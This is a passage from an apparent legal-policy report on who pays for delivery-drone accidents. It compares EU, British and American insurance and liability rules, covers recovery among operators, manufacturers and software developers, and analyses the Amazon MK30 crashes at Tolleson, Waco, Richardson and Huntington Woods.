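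## Insurance and recovery between the parties

A claim against a drone's operator or manufacturer is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Europe and Britain require commercial operators to buy enough insurance to cover most injuries, but not the worst ones. American federal law lets many operators fly without any. The company that pays the victim may not be the one most at fault, so it often tries to recover the money from the other companies involved. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the contracts they signed before the accident.

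### The European minimum

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) requires aircraft operators to insure every flight against liability to third parties, including people on the ground. The minimum cover, set in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off weight.

| Maximum take-off weight | Minimum cover per accident |
|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 0.75 million SDRs |
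| 500 kg to under 1,000 kg | 1.5 million SDRs |
| 1,000 kg to under 2,700 kg | 3 million SDRs |
| 500,000 kg or more | 700 million SDRs |

The European Commission (2008) explained that the required insurance cover rises with an aircraft's weight because heavier aircraft can do more damage. This scale works for airliners but hardly distinguishes between drones, because a 900-gram camera drone and a 450-kilogram cargo drone need the same cover.

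The lowest minimum is worth about $1 million, which would easily pay for a broken collarbone but not for a spinal injury. The National Spinal Cord Injury Statistical Center in Alabama puts the lifetime costs of an American paralysed in both legs at age 25 at well over $2 million, excluding lost earnings. The minimum also applies to the whole accident, so several victims may have to share it.

Germany caps strict liability for light aircraft at 750,000 SDRs, the same amount as the minimum insurance policy, so a minimum policy matches the most a drone's keeper can owe under that rule. Britain has no cap, and a British owner must pay anything above the policy limit from its own assets.

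Inflation has eroded the minimum cover for people on the ground. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Insurance Requirements for Air Carriers and Aircraft Operators* gives the same figure for light aircraft as the 2004 text, although prices in the euro area have risen by about half since then. The minimum for cargo rose from 17 to 22 SDRs per kilogram, in line with the limits in an international treaty, but no comparable treaty raises the minimum for people on the ground.

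### Gaps in the compulsory cover

The regulation exempts "model aircraft" under 20 kilograms from compulsory insurance but does not define them. Coverdrone, which sells drone insurance, says the exemption does not help commercial operators, so a business needs cover whatever its drone weighs. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, read the rule differently. It told the Law Commission that models above 20 kilograms need compulsory cover, and asked what the government planned for autonomous aircraft below that weight. Coverdrone's reading makes more sense, since a delivery drone is not a model in the ordinary sense of the word, but a definition would settle the point. Some countries go further than the EU minimum, such as Germany, which also requires hobbyists to insure.

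Commercial operators must also insure against war, terrorism, sabotage, hijacking and unlawful seizure of the aircraft. Ordinary liability policies often exclude these risks, so even an operator with a large policy can be breaking the law. According to sUAS News' *FPV UK membership now includes EC785/2004 compliant commercial drone insurance* (2026), the British flyers' association FPV UK now gives its members £1 million of commercial cover that includes these risks. The £1 million limit is not far above the legal minimum.

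Compulsory third-party cover starts when the motors receive power for take-off and ends when the drone is on the ground and its motors have stopped. So the regulation does not require the operator to insure against a battery catching fire on its charger and burning the building next door. The International Underwriting Association, a London insurers' body, warned the Law Commission about battery fires in flight and on the ground.

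In Britain, the company liable to a victim may not be the one with insurance. The regulation requires the operator to insure, but section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act usually makes the owner liable. If a leasing company owns the drone and a supermarket operates it on a ten-day hire, the victim's strict liability claim is against the leasing company, while the compulsory policy may name only the supermarket. A careful lease would require a policy that covers both companies.

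Exclusions can cause more serious problems. A Department for Transport impact assessment records one stakeholder's fear that new drone insurance policies might not cover accidents caused by "user error". If an insurer may refuse to pay because the pilot broke a rule, victims of the worst-behaved operators are the least likely to be compensated. Victims of uninsured drivers in Britain can claim from a fund financed by motor insurers, but the aviation regulation creates no such fund.

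### Insurance in the United States

Part 107 requires no insurance, and the August 2025 proposal for Part 108 would impose no general requirement either. An inspection firm can therefore fly over a footpath uninsured unless a state or a client requires cover. Minnesota requires commercial drone operators to carry insurance, and a bridge owner can make it a condition of the contract.

Separate federal rules require air carriers to have insurance, including companies that deliver parcels under Part 135. Small carriers registered as air taxis must have coverage of at least $75,000 per person and $300,000 per accident for people on the ground, plus $100,000 for property. A night in intensive care and a few operations could use up $75,000. Large delivery companies can pay far more than that from their own funds, so the low minimum mainly puts people hurt by small companies at risk of not being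 fully compensated.

The United States should require at least $1 million in liability insurance for commercial drone flights over the public. In most states, a victim must prove negligence, and one who wins may find that a small operator has no insurance to pay the claim. The requirement would cost careful operators little and would not change the rules on fault.

### Britain's plans and Recommendation 29

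Britain kept the European *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) after Brexit. Under the British text, ministers may change the minimum third-party cover only where changes to international agreements make it necessary, so they cannot raise it just because drones now fly over houses. The Department for Transport has promised legislation "when Parliamentary time allows" that would let ministers set drone insurance requirements by regulation, but it has not settled what those requirements will be.

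In Recommendation 29, the Law Commission also asked the government to consider operational risk, access to data, war risk, and pilots who fly several drones at once.

The government's review did not specifically consider flights with several drones per pilot. The current minimum applies to each aircraft, so if a software fault brought down 20 drones, the compulsory cover should total 15 million SDRs, or about $20 million. Many policies have an aggregate limit, which caps the total the insurer pays. If that limit were $5 million, the operator would have broken the rule, but the victims could not collect the missing $15 million from the insurer. The new regulations should therefore state how much cover a fleet needs for a single failure that affects several drones.

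Those consulted generally thought that the required cover should depend on the overall risk of the flight, not on the drone's weight or whether the flight is commercial. This would be an improvement, but the SAIL from the SORA assessment would be a poor basis for it. A SAIL can be lower because a crash is less likely, but the cover must still be enough to pay for a crash if one happens. The minimum cover should therefore depend on how many people the drone could hurt and how badly, while the likelihood of a crash should affect the premium.

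Insurers want data to set premiums and to work out who caused an accident. The International Underwriting Association asked for access to flight recorders, sensors and cameras, and cited the data-sharing provisions in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. It expects more disputes over liability without this access. The request is reasonable, but if only insurers had this right, it would help the operator's insurer sue the manufacturer and leave the injured person without the same evidence.

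Only one respondent raised war risk, but the Law Commission thought it could be significant for the whole drone insurance market. The problem is probably the price and availability of cover. A hobby club and a company flying over a power station are very different targets, and if insurers withdrew this cover after an attack, commercial operators could not lawfully fly. The existing regulation reduces the problem by letting operators insure war and terrorism risks up to an aggregate limit when they cannot get cover for each accident.

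### Recovering money from the other parties

If several companies are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contribution, which is a share of the money from another company liable for the same damage. In England, the court sets a share that is just and equitable given each party's responsibility, and the company seeking contribution normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to sue.

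An indemnity is a right to full reimbursement. Section 76 gives British aircraft owners this right against another party who is legally liable for the same damage, if the owner is liable only because of the strict liability rule. An owner that was itself careless can claim only a contribution.

The operator's insurer usually pays the victim and takes over the operator's right to sue, which lawyers call subrogation. The recovery claim is then often a dispute between two insurers. Proving that claim takes the same evidence about sensors and code that the victim would have needed in a product claim, and experts cost as much for a small loss as for a large one. An insurer that has paid €20,000 for a broken wrist will probably not spend €60,000 proving a defect in a neural network. Operators and their insurers therefore bear most small losses, including those caused by bad software.

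### Contracts that move the loss

Contracts can change how the parties share liability between themselves. A drone's software licence might require the operator to indemnify the developer against claims by third parties. If a pedestrian then recovers €500,000 from the developer, the operator has to reimburse the developer, even if the code was the sole cause of her injury. The pedestrian's rights stay the same because she never signed the licence.

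English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. But in *Thompson v T. Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that two businesses may agree which of them will bear the cost, since the victim is still compensated. One company had hired an excavator and its driver from another, and the driver's negligence killed a man. The contract required the hirer to bear the loss. A company that hires a delivery drone together with a remote pilot could likewise have to bear the loss caused by the pilot's negligence. Texas courts are stricter and enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract expressly provides for it.

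A licence can also cap what the developer owes. If the cap is one year's fees of €50,000, a manufacturer that has paid €500,000 for a fault in the code recovers a tenth of it. Many insurance policies exclude liability that the insured took on by contract, so an operator that buys such software should check whether its insurance covers the promises it makes in the licence.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer that builds a supplier's software into its drone loses its right to recover from that supplier if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the manufacturer agreed in the contract to waive the right. Micro and small enterprises generally have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting linked companies.

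The case for this rule is that a start-up could not survive one serious claim, while the manufacturer can test the code, insure the drone and include the cost in its price. But a developer that will never have to reimburse the manufacturer has less reason to look for rare faults. Manufacturers can refuse to give up their right to reimbursement, and they should agree to do so only if they have tested the code thoroughly.

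The waiver also has limited value to the developer because it binds only the manufacturer. The victim can still sue the developer for the full loss, and an operator that has paid compensation may still be able to recover it from the developer under national law. A small developer that wants protection against these claims also needs an indemnity from the manufacturer.

### One loss split three ways

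Suppose a drone in an EU country hits a cable and falls on a pedestrian, whose losses come to €1 million. The operator had ignored two reports of near misses, the manufacturer had skipped its usual cable tests, and the developer's update had made the software miss thin cables. A court assigns 20 per cent of the responsibility to the operator, 30 per cent to the manufacturer and 50 per cent to the developer.

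The operator's insurer pays the pedestrian the full €1 million. It then recovers €800,000 from the manufacturer, which is liable for the whole drone, including its code. The manufacturer in turn recovers €500,000 from the developer. The table shows who finally bears the loss in this case and in others, treating each company and its insurer as one party.

| Situation | Operator | Manufacturer | Developer |
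|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €200,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 |
| Developer insolvent and uninsured | €200,000 | €800,000 | €0 |
| Manufacturer insolvent and uninsured | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Operator insolvent and uninsured | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Small developer with a valid waiver | €200,000 | €800,000 | €0 |
| Licence caps the developer's debt to the manufacturer at €50,000 | €200,000 | €750,000 | €50,000 |
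| Operator has agreed to indemnify both | €1,000,000 | €0 | €0 |

The pedestrian receives €1 million in every row because at least one solvent company owes her the full amount. In Florida, where each party pays only its own share, she would lose half her compensation if the developer were insolvent.

The rows on insolvency assume that the loss stays with whichever company paid and could not recover. Some courts would instead spread the loss. If the developer became insolvent, they could divide its €500,000 share between the operator and the manufacturer in the ratio of 20 to 30, bringing their totals to €400,000 and €600,000 respectively. Spreading the loss is fairer when the operator and the manufacturer were independently at fault than when the manufacturer chose the developer and the operator had never heard of it.

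Compulsory insurance would keep an operator's insolvency from leaving claims unpaid. In Britain, a 2010 statute lets people with a claim against an insolvent company sue its liability insurer directly. The operator's policy therefore protects the manufacturer as well as the pedestrian. The aviation regulation does not require the manufacturer or the developer to insure, so an operator should ask for proof of their cover before buying.

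### Traffic management providers

A traffic management provider can cause an accident even though it doesn't own, build or fly the drone. For example, if it sends a delivery drone a six-hour-old wind forecast, the drone could meet a strong headwind, run out of battery and fall on a parked car. In Britain, the drone's owner would have to pay for the damage under strict liability, then prove that the provider was at fault to get the money back. Phippard, in *Aviation Autonomy Phase 2*, expects that claims against providers will typically depend on fault and involve the usual difficulties of disputes about complex technology.

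The Lloyd's Market Association supports this combination of strict liability for operators and fault-based liability for providers. It argues that someone hurt by a drone should not find it harder to get compensation than someone hurt by a crewed aircraft, and that no international framework makes providers strictly liable. The arrangement is sensible as long as the operator can pay, because the victim has one obvious defendant, and the operator and provider, which have lawyers and data, can resolve any dispute about the forecast afterwards.

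The argument about the forecast may still be hard to resolve. The FAA, which also responded to the British consultation, warned about automated traffic systems whose decisions nobody can trace. After an accident, investigators might be unable to tell whether the incoming data were wrong or the algorithm mishandled them. Providers could reduce this problem by storing the data they receive and every instruction they send, with the time of each.

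The Law Commission recommends extending two existing duties of air traffic service providers to drone traffic management. A provider would need arrangements to cover its potential liabilities. If it uses another provider's services, the two would have to agree how to allocate liability between them. In the example, an agreement with the weather supplier would settle in advance which of them pays for damage caused by a stale forecast, but it would not bind the car's owner.

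The recommendation does not fix the amount of cover. The Lloyd's Market Association prefers this because it fears rigid minimums would drive insurers out of a new market. Under the existing rules, the amount depends on the potential loss and on what cover insurers will sell. But one faulty feed could misdirect every drone over a city, and insurers may be least willing to cover that kind of loss. The specialist drone insurer Moonrock doubts that every provider is insurable under current insurance models, especially those that use new AI systems, and suggests independent checks of their software before they start work. A provider that cannot find an insurer for its worst plausible failure should serve fewer drones until it can.

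The Lloyd's Market Association also suggested that, where contracts don't specify who is liable, primary liability should fall by default on the provider at the top of the chain. This would give that provider a reason to negotiate with its suppliers and give insurers something definite to price. The Law Commission's summary does not include such a default, but the government could add one when it writes the certification rules. Those rules are at an early stage, and in June the CAA announced that it was seeking views on its initial thoughts (sUAS News, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management Certification Consultation*, 2026).

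## Who would pay: two delivery drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The damage was small, but the collisions make a good test of liability law because the drones were of the same design and Amazon had no warning until it lost the first one. Arizona law would probably require the crane's owner to prove that Amazon was careless, which is much easier for the second collision. English and German law would make Amazon pay for both collisions without proof of carelessness.

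### The morning of the collisions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The times below are from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the Board's files. They originally came from the drones' flight data, the crane's operator and Amazon.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
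| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47:24 | The first MK30 leaves the depot |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 200 feet up and 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second MK30 leaves the depot |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 60 feet up and 160 feet east of the crane |

A police sergeant quoted in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) believed the drones had been flying "back to back". The nine-minute gap matters because nobody could have stopped the second drone if it had been only seconds behind the first.

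The crane's operator reported that the top of the crane was at 197.3 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. Amazon had planned to fly at about 200 feet. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that it is unclear whether the second drone dropped before or after it hit the crane. That drone was flying east and lost contact east of the crane, so it probably hit the boom first and then fell. The exact height makes little difference to liability, because even at 200 feet a drone would have cleared the crane by less than three feet, and no careful operator would plan for so small a margin. The weather doesn't excuse the collisions either, since the air was calm and visibility was ten miles.

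The crane had paint marks but no structural damage. Both drones were badly damaged, and a battery broke loose and caught fire. Apart from the drones, the losses were therefore an inspection, a stopped job, any fire damage in the car parks where the drones landed, and the emergency response. The NTSB's files on the two drones record these facts but no probable cause.

### Four possible failures

Amazon scanned once in the morning and again around midday, so a crane that went up just after the first scan could stand unnoticed for nearly five hours. Hourly scans would have found this crane by 08:58, about 50 minutes before the first collision. The claim here is that Amazon was negligent in not scanning more often, and a jury would weigh the cost of extra scans against the harm they would prevent. If the FAA had approved the schedule, that would help Amazon but not decide the case.

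After the crash, Amazon introduced "enhanced visual landscape inspections", according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Under Arizona's rules of evidence, a claimant cannot use a later improvement like this to prove negligence, but can use it to show that better inspections were feasible if Amazon disputes that.

The second possible failure is obstacle detection, which would support a claim against the manufacturer or the software developer. The MK30 has a perception system that looks for a clear landing spot in an emergency, but the NTSB's files do not show whether it was also supposed to detect a crane in forward flight. Amazon's spokesperson was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology". If the drones did work as designed, the design did not ensure that a drone at cruising height would avoid a crane,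 which a victim could call a design defect. If the system should have detected the crane and didn't, the best evidence would be the sensor data, which Amazon holds.

The decision to launch the second drone is the strongest ground for a negligence claim. It left more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped, and reached the crane about a minute and a half later. A drone that has lost its battery cannot report its position, so the control centre presumably lost contact with the first drone almost at once. A careful operator would have held other flights on that route until it knew why, even if a parcel arrived late. Waiting would have been sensible even if staff suspected a fault in the drone rather than an obstacle, as Amazon might argue, because the second drone was the same model.

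The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle suggested "a systemic problem", according to FLYING. That is a fair criticism of the procedures, since the first crash did not prevent the second. The crashes are weaker evidence of faulty software, because both flights relied on the same outdated scan.

The crane company could also have warned Amazon. However, its crane was just under the 200-foot height at which federal law generally requires notice, and that notice would have gone to the FAA. Amazon would probably raise the lack of warning to reduce what it owed, not to claim for its own drones. Amazon could also argue that the crane's operator should have lowered the boom after the first impact, but he had stopped work to check for damage, and moving the boom before checking it could have been dangerous.

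### The crane's owner, a bystander and a bridge owner

The table shows the main claim each victim would have if the first drone had instead broken a pedestrian's leg or hit a public bridge. The EU example is Germany, with a drone that Amazon first used there after 9 December 2026.

| Victim | Arizona | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane's owner | Negligence claim against Amazon | Strict liability of the drone's owner, with no cap | Strict liability of the keeper, up to 750,000 SDRs per accident |
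| Injured pedestrian | Negligence claim against Amazon | The same | Strict liability of the keeper, up to €600,000 per person; uncapped product claim if the drone was defective |
| Bridge owner | Negligence claim against Amazon | The same | The same as for the crane's owner |

Arizona has no statute that makes aircraft owners strictly liable. Its courts often follow the *Restatement of Torts* where they have no precedent of their own, so a victim could ask a court to apply the Restatement's strict liability rule for ground damage. She should still prepare to prove negligence.

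American strict product liability generally applies to companies that sell or otherwise supply a product. Amazon builds the MK30 for its own use, so a victim in Arizona would probably have to show that Amazon designed the drone carelessly. Britain's Consumer Protection Act similarly gives a defence to a producer that never supplied the product to anyone. The new EU directive closes this gap by treating a company that builds drones for its own commercial use as a manufacturer.

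In Arizona, a victim's own fault reduces her damages but does not bar her claim. As in Florida, each defendant normally pays only its own percentage of the damages. An injured crane worker would be worse off than the pedestrian. He could claim workers' compensation but generally could not sue his employer. Under *Dietz v. General Electric* (1991), the jury can still assign the employer a share of the fault, and the worker could not recover that share as damages.

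Punitive damages are also less likely than in the Tesla case in Florida, because Arizona generally bars them if the product or service complied with a government approval. The public may have to pay for the hazardous materials team that responded in Tolleson. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court applying Arizona law held that a city could not recover its emergency costs after a derailment unless a statute allowed it.

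In England, three of the four failures would not matter to the crane owner's claim. The owner would have to show that the drones caused "material loss or damage". Paint marks alone might not be enough, but the cost of inspecting a boom after two collisions probably would be. The crane company's failure to warn could matter, because a victim's own negligence may reduce or defeat a claim under section 76.

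In Germany, two collisions nine minutes apart would probably count as two accidents, each with its own liability cap. The crane's owner would have three months to notify the drones' keeper. The new product liability law would not cover damage to the crane, because it is business property. The law could help a pedestrian whose losses exceeded the cap, unless Amazon had been using the drone commercially in Germany before 9 December 2026.

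The negligence claim would be easier if the drones hit a bridge instead of a crane. A bridge appears on maps for years, so Amazon could not blame the scan schedule or a missing notice and would have to explain its route or navigation. The largest cost might be closing the bridge for inspection. Drivers who lost business because of the resulting traffic would generally receive nothing in any of the three systems, which rarely compensate purely financial losses from an accident.

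### If three companies shared Amazon's roles

Because Amazon both built and operated the drone, a victim in Arizona does not need to know whether the scan or the drone's obstacle detection was at fault. If separate companies had flown the drone, built it and written its software, each could blame the others. The operator would argue that a delivery drone should detect a crane. The manufacturer would reply that its manual required a clear route, and the developer would say that the manufacturer had fitted a poor camera.

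Suppose the pedestrian lost $500,000 and an Arizona jury assigned 50 per cent of the fault to the operator, 15 to the manufacturer, 25 to the developer and 10 to the crane company. If the developer were insolvent and uninsured, she would not recover its $125,000 share. The manufacturer would not have to cover it, because Arizona's Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Premier Manufactured Systems* (2007), a case about a leaking water filter, that companies in the same supply chain each pay only for their own fault.

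In return, she could sue the manufacturer under strict product liability, because it would now have sold the drone. On balance she would still be better off suing Amazon alone, unless she could not prove carelessness.

In England and Germany, the split would matter much less to her because she could first claim from the drone's owner or keeper without proving fault.

### Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods

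Three later MK30 crashes happened at a different stage of the flight, as each drone climbed away from a home after delivering its parcel.

| Place and date | Struck | Cause, as far as known | Investigated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolleson, 1 October 2025 | Crane | Crane went up after the morning scan; no probable cause published | FAA and NTSB |
| Waco, Texas, 18 November 2025 | Internet cable | Why the drone did not avoid the cable is not established | FAA |
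| Richardson, Texas, 4 February 2026 | Apartment building | Amazon blames GPS interference | FAA |
| Huntington Woods, Michigan, 20 November 2026 | Fibre-optic cable, garage and power lines | Under investigation | FAA and NTSB |

In Waco, the drone clipped a thin cable and made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", an automatic descent to a clear spot. Amazon reported the event and paid for the repair. "This was not a crash," its spokesperson said in The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. The drone failed to avoid the cable, but that is a reasonable description of the landing.

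In Richardson, an Amazon manager told the city council that the size of the building had interfered with the drone's GPS. The city manager told Magill (2026, *Amazon Prime Air Adjusts Course After Richardson Setbacks*) that the drone had apparently struck a gutter as it climbed out of a small open area. Both may be true, because a drone with the wrong position could drift into a gutter. The drone fell within several feet of a pavement. Amazon then stopped delivering to larger apartment buildings there, which addresses the operator's choice of site, and promised that its engineers would work on the cause.

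The Huntington Woods flight delivered shampoo to a couple who had expected it to come by truck. According to the customer, the drone hit a fibre-optic cable on the way up, which knocked off a propeller. The drone came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reported that the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* has since reported that the agency is investigating.

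More scans for cranes would not have prevented any of these three crashes. The similarity between Waco and Huntington Woods could matter in court, because American judges often let a claimant use an earlier, similar accident to show that a company knew of a danger. Amazon would then have to explain what it had changed in the year after Waco. But such a case may never reach a judge. Amazon paid in Waco, took steps to have the Richardson building repaired, and offered to help the Michigan garage owner with his repairs. People who have been paid for minor damage have little reason to sue.

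### Which crashes investigators must examine

Congress charges the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Under federal rules, a drone crash counts as an accident only if it kills or seriously injures someone, or if it substantially damages a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval. Most broken bones count as serious injuries. Operators must also notify the NTSB of certain serious incidents, including those that cause more than $25,000 of damage to other people's property.

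The NTSB recorded Tolleson as an "incident" even though both drones were substantially damaged, probably because they flew under an FAA exemption instead of an airworthiness certificate. Oddly, this means a certified drone that crashes in the same way must be investigated, but a less thoroughly checked one need not be. The NTSB can still choose to investigate incidents, and it gave Tolleson a Class 3 investigation, which Unmanned Airspace describes as one that looks for safety issues behind the underlying causes. It did not investigate Waco, which it called a "non-action event", or Richardson.

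A small agency can sensibly decline to investigate a damaged cable, but that leaves the company's explanation largely untested in public, and early explanations can be wrong. After two MK30s crashed during a software test in Oregon in December 2024, Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with their sensors. The NTSB later found there had been no rain in the area, according to FLYING. Nobody has published a comparable check of the GPS explanation for the Richardson incident.

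Sources disagree on basic facts. The NTSB lists no injuries at Tolleson, but a police sergeant said one person was treated for smoke inhalation, according to The Washington Times (2025). OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, mentions a small grass fire in Richardson, but firefighters there said the drone never caught fire, according to FOX 4's *Amazon delivery drone crashes in North Texas*. Anyone who counts accidents from such registers should check the entries against local reports.

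Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of damages cases, but claimants can use its factual reports. The Tolleson timeline is therefore more useful in court than a finding of probable cause would be. English courts are more permissive. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to rely on an accident investigator's report.

The EU has chosen to require far more reports. Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* summarises a regulation published on 27 July 2026. Reportable drone events include any collision or near collision with an obstacle, any emergency manoeuvre to avoid one, and any fire on the drone. They also include losing track of the situation because of excessive workload. Reports of this could reveal when one person is watching too many drones.

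All four of Amazon's crashes would fit this list, and so would a drone that brakes just short of a cable. Near misses are worth reporting because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But victims will benefit only indirectly, since EU law does not let authorities use these reports to attribute blame or liability. That restriction is justified because staff who feared a lawsuit would report less. Victims also have another way to get evidence, since in a product claim they can ask the court to order disclosure.

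### Why outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate

The public cannot calculate a crash rate for the MK30 because it has neither a complete count of crashes nor the total flight hours. Amazon told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far in 2026. The company describes accidents as extremely rare, but the number of flights alone is not enough to work out flight hours.

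A rough estimate of the crash rate depends heavily on the assumed number and length of flights. If Richardson and Huntington Woods were the only crashes in 2026, the rate would be 60 crashes per million flight hours with 200,000 ten-minute flights, or about nine with 900,000 15-minute flights. Both figures are above the limit of four in the earlier SORA example for a suburb where everyone is outdoors, but below the limits for the versions with both roofs and a reliable parachute.

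Two crashes are also too few for a reliable rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average, with that amount of flying, runs from about one crash every four years to seven a year. The count may be too low as well, because a drone that comes down behind a warehouse attracts less attention than one that a resident films. The FAA could fix much of this by making delivery companies publish their flight hours and every collision, including those in which the drone lands safely.
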